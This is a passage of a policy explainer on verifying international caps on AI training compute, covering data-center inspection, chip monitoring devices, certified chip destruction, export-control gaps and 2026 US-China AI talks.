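A cap on training runs requires inspectors to know what happens inside a data center. They could measure its power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also slow the connections between chips so that the chips could run models for users but not train a large model together. A country might try to evade the cap by spreading a run over many small sites. Inspectors would have to visit in person until the chips themselves carry monitoring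 devices that can resist tampering by a government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop such devices.

A build-down would need most of the evidence that a stock limit needs, plus proof that chips had been destroyed. Under the MIRI draft, a broken or surplus chip would still count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Without this rule, a company could claim credit for retiring chips and then sell them abroad.

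Existing export controls don't provide this evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they depend on the ability to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted users from renting equivalent computing power over the internet. The controls themselves don't provide any of these abilities.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about limits on chips. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) described a further understanding that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington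 policy group, has recommended that the United States use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. It also cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.
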